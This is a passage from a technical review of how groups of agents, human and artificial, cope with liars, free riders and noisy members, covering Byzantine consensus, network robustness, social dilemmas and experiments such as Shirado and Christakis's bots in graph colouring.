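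Suppose five agents all hear one another. The four honest ones hold 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the Byzantine one sends 50. A plain average gives 19.2, which is higher than any honest value. With *f* = 1, the agents drop the lowest and highest values, 10 and 50, and average the rest to get 12.

The filter throws away an honest 10 along with the false 50 and doesn't identify the liar, but it works because no value outside the honest range can survive. If a value above all the honest ones survived, the *f* values dropped from the top would also be false, so there would be more than *f* liars.

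The liar can still send different values to different agents. If it sends 50 to two of them and 0 to the other two, the first pair gets 12, while the second pair drops 0 and 13 and gets 11. The honest values still move closer together, from 3 apart to 1. If the liar does this again, the next results are about 11.67 and 11.33, and the gap keeps shrinking to a third of its size each round.

With three agents, one liar can use the same trick to prevent agreement forever. Suppose the honest agents hold 10 and 13, and the liar sends 0 to the first and 50 to the second. The first agent sees 0, 10 and 13 and keeps the middle value, 10, while the second sees 10, 13 and 50 and keeps 13. If the liar repeats this every round, neither honest agent ever changes its value. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, prove that no step-by-step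 method of this kind can tolerate *f* faulty agents unless there are more than 3*f* agents in total, which is the same as the 3B + 1 condition.

Trimming is most useful in large networks, because an agent can do it knowing only its neighbours' values. Vaidya and colleagues study a version in which agents trim the values they receive but always keep their own. In this version, each agent needs incoming links from at least 2*f* + 1 others.

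Having many links does not guarantee agreement, however. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network in two halves, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own half and to exactly one agent in the other. Suppose there are 20 agents, with one half starting at 0 and the other at 100. With *f* = 1, every agent discards the single value from the other half as an extreme, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all 20 are honest. The network's connectivity is 10, so by Dolev's conditions a method that relays messages could withstand four Byzantine agents.

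Vaidya and colleagues give the exact condition that rules out such stalemates. For any set of at most *f* possible liars and any two separate groups drawn from the remaining agents, at least one group must contain an agent that hears from at least *f* + 1 agents outside its group, not counting the possible liars. That is too many outside values for the agent to dismiss as the work of *f* liars.

Much of the research uses a simpler property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues developed a trimming method that uses only local information. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram explain that this kind of trimming is guaranteed to work if the network is (2*f* + 1)-robust. It then withstands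 up to *f* Byzantine agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, so the total in a large network can be far more than *f*. The network in two halves is only 1-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) adds that 2*f*-robustness is not always enough.

Zhang and colleagues prove that determining a network's robustness is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large network. They also find that one standard kind of random network becomes robust at about the same density of links at which it becomes well connected, so the network in two halves may be unusual. But an organisation of close-knit teams with few links between them is more like those two halves than like a random network. Designers who can choose the links have an easier task, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*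 (2025) shows how to achieve the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links.

### What the theorems guarantee

A group that meets these conditions can still fail, because the theorems guarantee only that a suitable method exists. In a fully connected group of 100, a suitable method can withstand 33 Byzantine agents, but if the members average what they hear, one stubborn agent is enough to bring them all to its own value.

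A group with too many Byzantine agents may still reach agreement. Some pattern of misbehaviour would defeat any method the group might use, but the actual Byzantine agents may not behave that way. In the three-agent trimming example, a liar that sends 50 to both honest agents makes them both choose 13, so they agree at once. As *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* points out, success beyond the 3B + 1 limit therefore does not contradict the theory. The limit is also easy to cross without noticing. The eight honest language models that Berdoz and colleagues tested were within it when they faced three saboteurs, but not when they faced four.

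The methods also depend on a good estimate of how many agents might be Byzantine. Suppose five honest agents hold 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and two Byzantine agents both send 50. With *f* = 2, the trimmed average is 13. With *f* = 1, one 50 remains after trimming and the average is 20.

Agents can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues note that their methods make every computer use the same reading from a faulty sensor, even if that reading is meaningless, so an important measurement needs several sensors. Trimming keeps the result within the range of the honest values, but a liar can still shift it within that range. In the five-agent example, the liar could decide whether the honest agents moved to 11 or to 12.

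## Theory: free riders in shared resources and threshold goods

The agreement methods in the previous section tolerate a fixed share of faulty agents because the honest ones follow the rule whatever happens. No such general limit exists for free riders. How much one defector, an agent that doesn't contribute or doesn't limit its use of the resource, directly harms the others depends on the payoffs of the game. The others also act in their own interest, so they may stop cooperating in response, which can do far more harm than the defector did.

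### What one defector costs

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give simple payoff formulas for three social dilemmas. In their linear public goods game, each of *n* players has one unit to contribute or keep, and *k* is the number by which the game multiplies the contributions. If *x* players contribute, the payoffs are:

- contributor: *kx*/*n*
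- defector: *kx*/*n* + 1

A player who stops contributing gains 1 − *k*/*n* and reduces each other player's payoff by *k*/*n*. With *k* = 2, that loss is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.008 in a group of 256. The group's total payoff falls by one unit in both cases. Each defection lowers the total by the same amount, so no single defector is decisive, and a group in which half the players defect still gets half the benefit of full cooperation.

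A single free rider can do more damage in a threshold game. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the group avoids a disaster only if at least *m* players contribute, and everyone then receives *k*, including those who kept their unit. Suppose there are ten players with one unit each, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. The group's total is highest, at 25, when exactly five contribute. If one of those five withdraws, the four remaining contributions are wasted and the total drops to 6, which is less than the 10 units the group would have had if nobody had contributed.

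The same defector would do no harm in a group with more contributors than the threshold requires. If all ten players contribute, five can stop and the group will still meet the threshold, and each one who stops raises the group's total payoff by one unit.

Free riding tends to use up this slack. When six players contribute, any one of them can safely withdraw and keep the unit, but if two do so at once, the group misses the threshold. When exactly five contribute, nobody gains by withdrawing, because it would save one unit and lose two. Self-interest can therefore keep a group at the threshold, but a single mistake there causes the disaster.

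In a weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group sets the benefit everyone receives. If each household maintains one stretch of a flood wall, for example, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Suppose each household chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and receives 20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 times its own. If all choose 7, each gets 70. If one household always chooses 1, each of the others gets −50 by staying at 7 but 10 by dropping to 1, so they do best to drop. In laboratory versions of the game, large groups of people often end up at low effort.

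Occasional slips do a lot of harm in weakest-link tasks, as they do in all-or-nothing colouring. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of slipping, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each agent could slip only about once in 2,000 attempts for the group to have a 95% chance of avoiding any slips.

### A stock that regrows

A common-pool resource adds a delay, because today's catch reduces what is left to regrow. In Willis and colleagues' model, the stock starts at capacity, the most the environment can support. In each round, a restrained user takes 1/(2*n*) of the current stock, where *n* is the number of users, and a defector takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, the group takes half the stock and the other half grows back to capacity. If everyone defects, they take the whole stock at once and it never recovers.

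Willis and colleagues don't report what happens when a constant share of users defects, but it can be calculated from their equations. Let *s* be the stock as a fraction of capacity and *c* the share of users who are restrained. The group takes 1 − *c*/2 of the stock, which leaves *sc*/2. An amount *x* left after the harvest grows to *x*(3 − 2*x*) by the next round, so the stock is steady when

*s* = (*sc*/2)(3 − *sc*), which gives *s* = (3 − 2/*c*)/*c*.

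The table applies this formula to groups with one permanent defector. The last two columns compare each user's long-run catch per round with what that user would catch if everyone were restrained.

| Users | Steady stock | Restrained user's catch | Defector's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 98% | 98% | 197% |
| 16 | 92% | 92% | 185% |
| 8 | 82% | 82% | 163% |
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 89% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

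The damage rises steeply as more users defect. One defector in 64 reduces the others' catch by 2%, while one in four reduces it by more than half. Once a third of the users defect, no stock survives, because the users take at least two thirds of it each round and a small stock can at most triple between rounds.

Collapse depends on the share of defectors, so a larger group can withstand more of them. But its members also have more reason to defect. In a group of four, a lone defector eventually catches less than it would have if everyone had held back, while in a group of 64 it catches almost twice as much for as long as the others hold back. This fits the simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which selfish strategies did more damage in groups of 64 than in groups of four.

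Even in the group of four, it takes many rounds for defecting to leave the defector worse off. The stock falls to 84% of capacity after one round and is still at 51% after ten. Over the 20 rounds that Willis and colleagues used, the defector would catch about 15% more than if everyone showed restraint, and each of the other three would catch about 42% less. A defector that looks only 20 rounds ahead therefore has no reason to stop.

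### How the others respond

These calculations hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but many agents are conditional cooperators and cooperate only if enough others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled choices of this kind, such as whether to join a riot, by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act first. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Raising the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 would barely change the crowd's average threshold, but the riot would stop at one person.

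Cooperation can unravel in the same way. Suppose ten conditional cooperators play the linear public goods game with *k* = 2. The first contributes even if nobody else does, the second contributes only if at least one other player does, and so on up to the tenth, who contributes only if all nine others do. When all ten contribute, every player's condition is met and the total payoff is 20.

If a permanent defector replaces the agent that needs no others, the agent that needs nine sees only eight and stops. The agent that needs eight then sees seven and stops too, and so on until the agent that needs one other is left alone and stops. The total falls to 10. One unit of that loss is the defector's own missing contribution, and the other nine come from the other agents' reactions.

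If the defector replaces the agent that needs nine others, the remaining nine agents keep cooperating, because each sees eight cooperators and none needs more than that. The group loses one contribution, and the total is 19. In general, replacing the agent that needs *t* others leaves *t* cooperators. A defector in a random position would leave 4.5 cooperators on average, but the number could be anything from zero to nine.

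A group of identical agents can tolerate defectors only up to a sharp limit. If each of ten agents cooperates only when at least six others do, three defectors leave seven cooperators, each of whom still sees six others cooperating. A fourth defector leaves six cooperators who each see only five, so they all stop. Tests with one, two and three defectors would show only small losses, and a tester might wrongly conclude that a fourth would also do little harm.

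A brief mistake affects a group differently from permanent defection. Suppose the agents respond to what they saw in the previous round. In the group with mixed thresholds, if the agent that needs nobody stops cooperating for one round, the agent that needs nine stops for one round and then resumes. This group would recover even from a complete breakdown, because the agent that needs nobody would start again and the others would follow in order of their thresholds.

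The group in which everyone needs six others to cooperate keeps cooperating after up to three slips in the same round. Four slips would end cooperation for good, because nobody will restart alone. If each agent slips 1% of the time, four or more will slip in the same round only about once in 500,000 rounds. Four permanent defectors would end cooperation immediately.

### Defectors that others can't identify

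Cleverer agents could not necessarily avoid the weakness of conditional cooperation by tolerating a few defectors, because each agent would then be tempted to defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that this temptation can rule out cooperation altogether in large anonymous groups.

One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Players meet in random pairs and don't know whom they are facing. Earlier work had shown that rational players can sustain cooperation here through contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. Players cooperate because they fear setting this off. The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1994 that one "crazy" player who always defects would therefore make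 cooperation break down.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that no other strategy solves the problem if each player has a small, independent chance of being a committed defector. Suppose there are 1,000 players and each has a 1% chance, so there are about ten committed defectors on average. If a rational player secretly copies them, the group might see eleven defectors instead of ten. But eleven committed defectors are nearly as likely as ten, with a probability of about 11% compared with 13%. The group can't punish everyone whenever it sees eleven, because it would often do so when no rational player had defected. The imitator therefore goes unpunished and earns more than the cooperators, so every rational player has the same incentive to defect. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, rational players almost always defect.

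The result holds however patient the players are, although patience normally helps cooperation by giving more weight to future punishment. It depends on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew that there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would reveal that a rational player had cheated. The argument is also weaker when the average number of defectors is low. When the group expects only one, an imitator can change the probability of some outcomes by as much as 37 percentage points, compared with about 4 when it expects 100.

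Recognising individuals helps only if the group can make defectors worse off than the average member. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), players in a public goods game can send money to those who contribute. These rewards don't sustain cooperation in a large group, because a player who neither contributes nor pays rewards always does better than average. Fines on non-contributors can sustain it. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate with known defectors can also work, provided that players are patient and can see what everyone does. The choice between rewards and penalties matters more here than the exact number of defectors.

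*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found that a community can also preserve cooperation by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then lose some of the gains from trading with outsiders.

### Stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) simulated 10,000 agents to test whether a few stubborn cooperators could start cooperation, just as a few stubborn defectors can end it. Some agents, called zealots, always cooperated. The others played against the whole population and then sometimes copied another agent. They were more likely to copy an agent the more it had out-earned them.

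In the stag hunt, where hunting the stag counts as cooperation, the share of ordinary agents who cooperated jumped from almost zero to 100% when zealots made up about 15% of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding zealots had little effect even when they made up a large minority. The results differ because a stag hunter does better when more of the others hunt stags, so with enough zealots, ordinary agents gain by cooperating too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, and extra cooperators only give it more to exploit.

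The 15% figure for the stag hunt depends on selection pressure, which is how strongly agents favour high earners when they copy. In Cardillo and Masuda's equations for an infinite population, the pressure used in the simulations gave a threshold of about 40 zealots for every 100 ordinary agents. Weaker pressure lowered it to about eight, and very strong pressure removed the switch. The prisoner's dilemma, which had shown no switch, did show one under a different copying rule and on networks where a few agents had very many links.

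Cardillo and Masuda did not test stubborn defectors, but their model suggests that these would need the same share of the population to destroy established cooperation as stubborn cooperators need to create it. In their stag hunt without zealots, whichever strategy the majority uses earns more, and swapping the labels "cooperator" and "defector" changes nothing that affects copying. Many real tasks are less balanced. If cooperation has the higher payoff only when more than 80% of the population cooperates, and agents always choose the option with the higher payoff, stubborn defectors need to make up only a fifth of the population to end cooperation.

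When agents in this model play the prisoner's dilemma, one stubborn defector can destroy cooperation that a large minority of stubborn cooperators could not restore. The defector earns more than the cooperators around it, so some of them copy it, and the copies also earn more. An ordinary defector might switch back to cooperating by chance before defection spreads, but a stubborn one does not. In the stag hunt, a lone defector earns less than the cooperators, so they have no reason to copy it.

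### Players who want to do harm

A free rider harms the group only as a side effect of pursuing its own gain, whereas a malicious player tries to do as much damage as possible. The price of malice, introduced earlier, measures how much worse off malicious players make a group of selfish ones. Moscibroda and colleagues calculated it for their anti-virus game.

The *n* computers in this game form a grid. Protecting one costs its owner 1, and an infection costs *L*. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads through every unprotected computer linked to it. An owner in an unprotected cluster of *q* computers therefore has an expected loss of *Lq*/*n*, and buys protection only if the cluster has more than *n*/*L* computers.

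Suppose there are 10,000 computers in 100 columns of 100, and an infection costs 100. One stable arrangement protects every second column. Each unprotected column is then a cluster of 100 whose members have an expected loss of exactly 1, so nobody gains by changing. The total cost is 10,000. Now suppose ten malicious owners, one in each of ten neighbouring protected columns, only pretend to have bought protection. Each of their computers connects the unprotected columns on either side, so 11 unprotected columns and the ten malicious owners' computers form a single cluster of 1,110.

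The game's cost formula now gives each honest owner in that cluster an expected loss of about 11 instead of 1, and the total cost rises to about 21,100. One owner in a thousand has more than doubled the cost to everyone else. With 49 liars, all 50 unprotected columns join up and the cost is about 26 times the original. The damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars, because each one adds more victims to the cluster and makes the virus more likely to reach everyone already in it.

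These liars succeed because the others don't know they exist. When the others do know, their extra caution can benefit the group, a benefit Moscibroda and colleagues call the "fear factor". They prove that it can improve the group's welfare by at most a factor of about 27, but not that any group would gain that much.

Malicious players can also keep the game from reaching a stable state. If one repeatedly switches its protection on and off, its neighbours may have to keep changing their own decisions. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two malicious players are enough to prevent stability on any network. One is enough on some networks, but not where every computer is linked to every other.

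A malicious player can help the others even when no one is afraid, an effect that Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008) call the "windfall of malice" in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*. They describe a three-player dilemma in which each player can cooperate, defect or "inspect". Inspecting hurts the inspector and anyone who defects. No selfish player would do it, but a malicious one accepts the harm in order to hurt the others. The other two then do best to cooperate, and both can end up better off than when all three were selfish.

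Babaioff and colleagues mainly study road traffic, in which selfish drivers choose the fastest route and a malicious player controls a small share of the cars. They define the price of malice as the rate at which the other drivers' delay rises with that share. This rate can be high. Suppose traffic divides evenly among 11 parallel routes, each with one bottleneck where delay is proportional to traffic. If connecting roads let malicious cars pass through all 11 bottlenecks in one trip, a player who controls 1% of the traffic can raise everyone else's delay by about 10%.

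In another network, malicious cars reduce the average delay. Selfish drivers there overuse some shared roads because they ignore the delay they cause others. Malicious cars add to the congestion on those roads, which pushes some drivers onto an alternative where they slow nobody down. The benefit is small when delay is proportional to traffic: the average delay falls by about 0.1% when 1% of cars are malicious. The benefit is larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic, and Babaioff and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit.

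Such a windfall is possible only because the selfish group was doing badly to begin with. It would be better to get the same benefit without the malicious player, but *Fear in Mediation* proves that in these traffic games, a trusted mediator who recommends a route to each driver cannot improve on the best outcome selfish drivers could reach by themselves.

The windfall also depends on the malicious player being short-sighted. It chooses the most harmful routes given where the other drivers are now, and ignores how they will respond. If its cars took the same routes as the selfish drivers they replaced, the delay would not change, and the other drivers would be worse off than under the attack.

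## Experiments with people and bots on graph colouring

In simulations, a little randomness can free a stuck network, while too much keeps it from settling. The simulated agents follow a greedy rule exactly, but people experiment, lose patience and try to signal to one another, so a human group already contains some noise before anyone adds a bot.

### How people colour networks without bots

Kearns and colleagues ran their 38 games on six kinds of network. Half of the solved games took 44 seconds or less. The shape of the network made a large difference. Players solved 25 of 26 games on the four networks based on a ring, but only 6 of 12 on the two built by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

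People finished faster on rings with long-distance links. Games lasted 144 seconds on average on a plain ring, 66 seconds on a ring with 20 extra links, and 41 seconds on one with two highly connected "leaders". But a simple program that kept recolouring nodes in conflict needed about 23 times as many colour changes on the leader ring as on the plain one. A network that is hard for simulated agents may therefore be easy for people.

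Showing players the whole network sped up the ring games, but players failed in all four preferential-attachment games with a full view. The researchers suggest that the complicated, fast-changing picture may have overloaded players or distracted them from their own neighbours. A full view therefore does not reliably resolve gridlock, even when everyone wants the same outcome.

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) had 36 students play colouring and consensus games. In a consensus game, everyone has to choose the same colour. The basic network was a chain of six tight clusters of six players each, and the researchers moved some of the links to random places. The students solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games within three minutes. Moving more links made colouring slower and consensus faster.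 A likely reason is that a tight cluster can sort out its own colours almost independently, but clusters that have each agreed on a different colour have very few links through which to settle on one.

A small cluster of holdouts played a large part in the one consensus game that failed. Most players had chosen blue, but the cluster stayed orange. The cluster eventually switched to blue, but by then orange had spread to other players and was the majority colour near the end of the game.

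Judd and colleagues also measured how often players changed colour and how long they kept colours that clashed with the group's needs. They conclude that both instability and stubbornness seem to hurt coordination. Their figures don't clearly support this, because both behaviours correlate negatively with running time, between −0.66 and −0.81. Taken literally, this means games with more of either behaviour tended to finish sooner. The correlations also can't separate cause from effect. If players change colour most at the start, for example, short games will show high rates of change.

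### Three bots among seventeen people

Shirado and Christakis controlled the amount of noise directly by programming some of the players. They recruited 4,000 people from an online labour market for 230 sessions, and each person played once. Each session used three colours and a new 20-node network built by preferential attachment. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. They earned $2 for turning up and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time, with no bonus if the group had not solved the network after five minutes.

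Thirty sessions had 20 human players each. In another 180, bots took three of the 20 positions, and the researchers didn't tell the players. Each bot made a choice every 1.5 seconds, about a person's reaction time. It picked one of the three colours at random with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, and otherwise took the colour least common among its neighbours. The bots occupied the three positions with the most links ("central"), the three with the fewest ("peripheral"), or three random ones. The three probabilities and three placements gave nine combinations, with 20 sessions each.

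The table shows how many sessions each combination solved and the median time in seconds, counting unsolved sessions as 300 seconds.

| Bot noise | Central | Random position | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 of 20 (170.6) | 9 of 20 (300.0) | 10 of 20 (267.2) |
| 10% | 17 of 20 (103.1) | 11 of 20 (269.1) | 13 of 20 (159.3) |
| 30% | 10 of 20 (298.1) | 10 of 20 (297.3) | 14 of 20 (70.6) |

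Groups of people alone solved the problem in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with central bots at 10% noise solved it in 17 of 20, with a median time 55.6% shorter. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly sessions finish and accounts for unfinished ones, gave P = 0.015 for this difference. If the bots had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from people alone.

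The easiest network had 13,824 valid colourings, and the hardest had six, which were all the same solution with the three colours swapped. The central bots with 10% noise helped most on networks with few solutions.

In the last 20 sessions, three central nodes kept fixed colours from a known full solution. These groups solved 18 of 20 networks, with a median time of 133.1 seconds, and did not differ significantly from the groups with central bots at 10% noise (P = 0.675). Shirado and Christakis call the two methods equally effective, although 20 sessions of each could easily miss a moderate difference. Stubborn nodes can help like this only if someone has already found a solution. In the researchers' simulations, giving three nodes random fixed colours made the network unsolvable 62% of the time. The experiment with people did not test stubborn nodes whose colours were wrong.

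### How the bots changed people's play

When people played without bots, they made a change that added conflicts in about 4% of the cases where they could have. A bot with 10% noise was not much more erratic. It made a random change on about 7% of its turns, since a third of its random picks would repeat the colour it already had. A bot with 30% noise did so on 20% of its turns. Bots without noise were steadier than the average person.

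Central bots with no noise reduced the number of conflicts but made gridlock last longer. They also made the people in the network behave less randomly, and people with a middling number of links were especially likely to get stuck. An agent that follows the rules perfectly can therefore hold a group back by discouraging the small deviations that would have ended the gridlock.

Central bots with 30% noise, by contrast, raised the total number of conflicts and led people throughout the network, including those with few links, to make more bad changes. Their effect on gridlock is less clear. Gridlock across the whole network lasted less time than in groups without bots, but when Shirado and Christakis broke the results down by players' number of links, they found about as much gridlock as without bots.

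With 10% noise, the central bots led to fewer conflicts and shorter gridlock. Well-connected people behaved more randomly, and people at the edges of the network less randomly. Gridlock also eased on links between people who had no bot among their neighbours, so the bots helped by more than just being easy to work around. However, people were less satisfied with their neighbours' actions when the bots were noisier, even though groups did best with moderate noise.

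The harmful effects on play did not significantly increase failure. Groups of people alone solved 67% of their networks, compared with 60% for groups with noiseless central bots (log-rank test, P = 0.827) and 50% for groups with 30% noise (P = 0.350). The experiment therefore does not show that a few noisy agents prevent coordination.

The experiment also does not show that noisy bots are harmless. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of at least 30 percentage points in the share of networks solved, so smaller harms could easily go unnoticed. For central bots with 30% noise, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference from people alone runs from 44 points lower to 11 points higher.

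The benefit also looks more modest when the three placements are combined. Groups solved 52% of networks with noiseless bots, 68% with 10% noise and 57% with 30% noise. On average, then, bots with 10% noise did about as well as the people they replaced, and their main advantage was over noiseless bots. In a statistical model of the 180 bot sessions that adjusted for bot placement and network difficulty, groups whose bots had 10% noise were about 1.7 times as likely to reach a solution at any given moment as groups with noiseless bots (P = 0.024). Central placement had no significant effect by itself in that model (P = 0.109), but its combination with 10% noise did in a more detailed model.

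### How well the headline result holds up

The main weakness is that the researchers compared nine bot combinations with the same control group and only one clearly differed from it. If none of the bots had any effect, and the nine tests were independent, at least one would reach P = 0.015 or lower about 13% of the time. A common correction for nine tests requires a P value below about 0.0056, which the headline result does not meet.

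Two checks make chance a less plausible explanation. Before comparing conditions separately, Shirado and Christakis tested whether all of them could have the same pattern of solution times, and rejected this with P = 0.024. This indicates that some conditions differed, but not necessarily that groups with bots differed from groups of people alone. The second check adjusted for network difficulty, because every session used a new network. With this adjustment, the P value for central bots with 10% noise fell to 0.005, just within the stricter limit.

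The evidence that the bots helped groups finish faster is stronger than the evidence that they helped more groups succeed. Groups with bots solved 17 of 20 networks and groups without them solved 20 of 30, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a P value of about 0.2 for the difference. The bots may have mainly helped groups that would have found a solution anyway.

Even the median time is unreliable with so few sessions. Groups with peripheral bots at 30% noise had the shortest median in the whole experiment, 70.6 seconds, though the theory gives little reason to favour that combination. Twelve of those 20 groups finished within 90 seconds, but six never finished, and the log-rank test found no significant difference from groups of people alone (P = 0.285).

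The sessions without bots offer some independent support for the main result. Groups did best when their three best-connected people made an intermediate number of bad changes, as the successful bots did. However, there were only 30 such sessions, and the experiment did not control how erratically those people played.

Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions in which 340 new players could see which of their neighbours were bots, using the same networks as the sessions with central bots at 10% noise. The typical solution time was 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 seconds when the bots were not identified, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.435). One player preferred to work with the humans, while another kept changing colour to give the bots more room to resolve conflicts elsewhere.

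The follow-up makes it less likely that the benefit depends on deception. It is weaker evidence that the original result replicates, because it compared visible bots with hidden ones, not with a new group made up only of people. The finding also does not carry over to every game. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were playing with bots. In the colouring game, by contrast, nobody could gain by exploiting a bot.

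Shared pay may matter for the same reason. Gächter suggests adding rewards for local success, like those that workers in a large organisation or supply chain often receive. People with a conflict-free colour might then refuse to give it up, as in the bowtie.

The game also stopped at the first solution, so it did not test whether groups could keep one. If play had continued with three bots at 10% noise, the first random colour change would have come after about eight seconds on average, or about three seconds at 30% noise. A bot would usually correct itself on its next turn, but its neighbours might already have reacted.

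### Later experiments

No direct replication of the experiment with people appears to have been published. The closest follow-up is a consensus game run by the same research group. Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*, recruited 3,456 people for 216 groups of 16. Each group had five minutes to agree on red or blue. If it succeeded, the half that preferred the winning colour earned $1.25 each and the other half earned $0.75, plus a bonus for speed. If it failed, everyone received only the basic payment.

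In this experiment, the software added noise by showing the wrong colour in some of the views between neighbours, which it selected at random every 15 seconds. The players were not told that this could happen. Two players in each group were labelled leaders, and the views between them and their neighbours were always accurate. At a noise level of 5%, a group had two or three false views at any moment.

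| Noise | Groups that agreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24 of 72 (33%) |
| 5% | 18 of 72 (25%) |
| 10% | 9 of 72 (13%) |

The harm was statistically significant (P = 0.003), and noise also slowed the groups that did agree. The researchers preregistered their main tests and studied 72 groups at each noise level, so the result is better supported than any single comparison in the 2017 experiment.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Jones and Christakis had thought that noise might trick stubborn players into compromising, but players were already compromising without it. Even when only one of their four neighbours showed the colour they liked less, they chose that colour more than 10% of the time. Because there was little gridlock to break, false information mostly led people away from agreement. Jones and Christakis suggest that people may be "naturally noisy" in tasks that call for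 matching but not in tasks that call for differing, or that colouring may be harder on the networks researchers have used.

The comparison has limits because both the task and the kind of noise changed. A noisy bot's neighbours see the colour it actually holds and can respond to it sensibly, whereas a player with a false view responds to something that isn't there. An experiment with randomly acting bots in a consensus game would show whether the harm comes from the task or from the kind of noise.

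More recent studies replace simple bots with language models, but none repeats the colouring experiment with mixed groups. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) calls the 2017 work a valuable framework but notes that it did not study realistic AI systems. Its own experiment is a guessing game in which people and AI agents pass their best guesses along a chain. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), two players describe the same picture and earn more the closer their sentences are in meaning. Some of the AI agents are told to prioritise matching their partner. This experiment differs from Shirado and Christakis's in that it varies the agents' willingness to adapt rather than their randomness, and it rewards near matches.

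Other studies use colouring or similar tasks in groups without people. *LoopBench* (2025) asks language models to colour a network when each can see only its neighbours. One of them, OpenAI's o3, almost never added conflicts once it had converged. Such steadiness would help a group keep a solution, but the 2017 results with noiseless bots suggest that it could also leave human partners stuck. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) gives 36 language models a red-or-blue consensus game with unequal payoffs, much like the one Jones and Christakis used.

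Language models can also be more volatile than people and more inclined to act, as *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found in a game where a group's numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Adding language models to a human group could therefore introduce too little noise or too much, depending on the model and the task. Yasseri and colleagues point out that results from all-AI groups need direct tests in mixed groups.

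One experiment in their review shows how helpful automation can damage coordination between people. Shirado and others had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a task that sometimes required one driver to give way to the other. Automatic steering assistance made drivers less likely to give way in return, even after the researchers switched it off.

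## Experiments with people: free riders and committed minorities

People in the colouring experiments mostly wanted the same outcome, so they had little reason to worry that a neighbour was exploiting them. When players can gain at one another's expense, an uncooperative member can harm the group by withholding a contribution and by leading others to withhold theirs.

### One selfish player in a group of three

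To separate those two effects, researchers need to know who is selfish before a group starts playing. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a free rider from a player who gives little because the others give little. In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) therefore tested people before assigning them to groups. Their 2009 draft, *One Bad Apple*, describes the method in detail.

On an earlier day, each person stated how much they would give to a shared pot for each average amount the other players might give. The researchers classified people as selfish if they always gave nothing or almost nothing, and as conditional cooperators if they gave more when others did. They then recruited 102 people of these two types and formed 34 groups of three, covering every possible mix. Each group played 15 rounds of a public goods game.

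Each player received 20 tokens each round, and every token put in the pot earned each of the three members half a token. If all three gave everything, each finished the round with 30 tokens. A player who gave nothing while the other two gave everything finished with 40 and left them with 20 each.

The researchers told 16 of the groups which types they contained. The table shows how many tokens the average member gave in the first round.

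| Group | Told its make-up | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Three selfish players | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Two selfish, one conditional cooperator | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| One selfish, two conditional cooperators | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Three conditional cooperators | 16.0 | 9.5 |

One selfish player did not stop a group from cooperating. With both columns combined, the average gift was 12.0 tokens in groups of three conditional cooperators and 8.7 in groups with one selfish player, so the group's total was about ten tokens lower. It would have been 12 lower if the selfish player had given nothing and the others had not reacted. The others could hardly have reacted yet, because nobody had seen what anyone else would give.

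The selfish players were also less selfish than their earlier answers suggested. Groups of only selfish players gave about a quarter of their tokens in the first round. A program that never contributes would be a more extreme free rider than most of these people.

De Oliveira and colleagues found that selfish players reduced total contributions over the whole game. The selfish players gave less, and the conditional cooperators grouped with them also gave less, especially when there were two selfish players instead of one.

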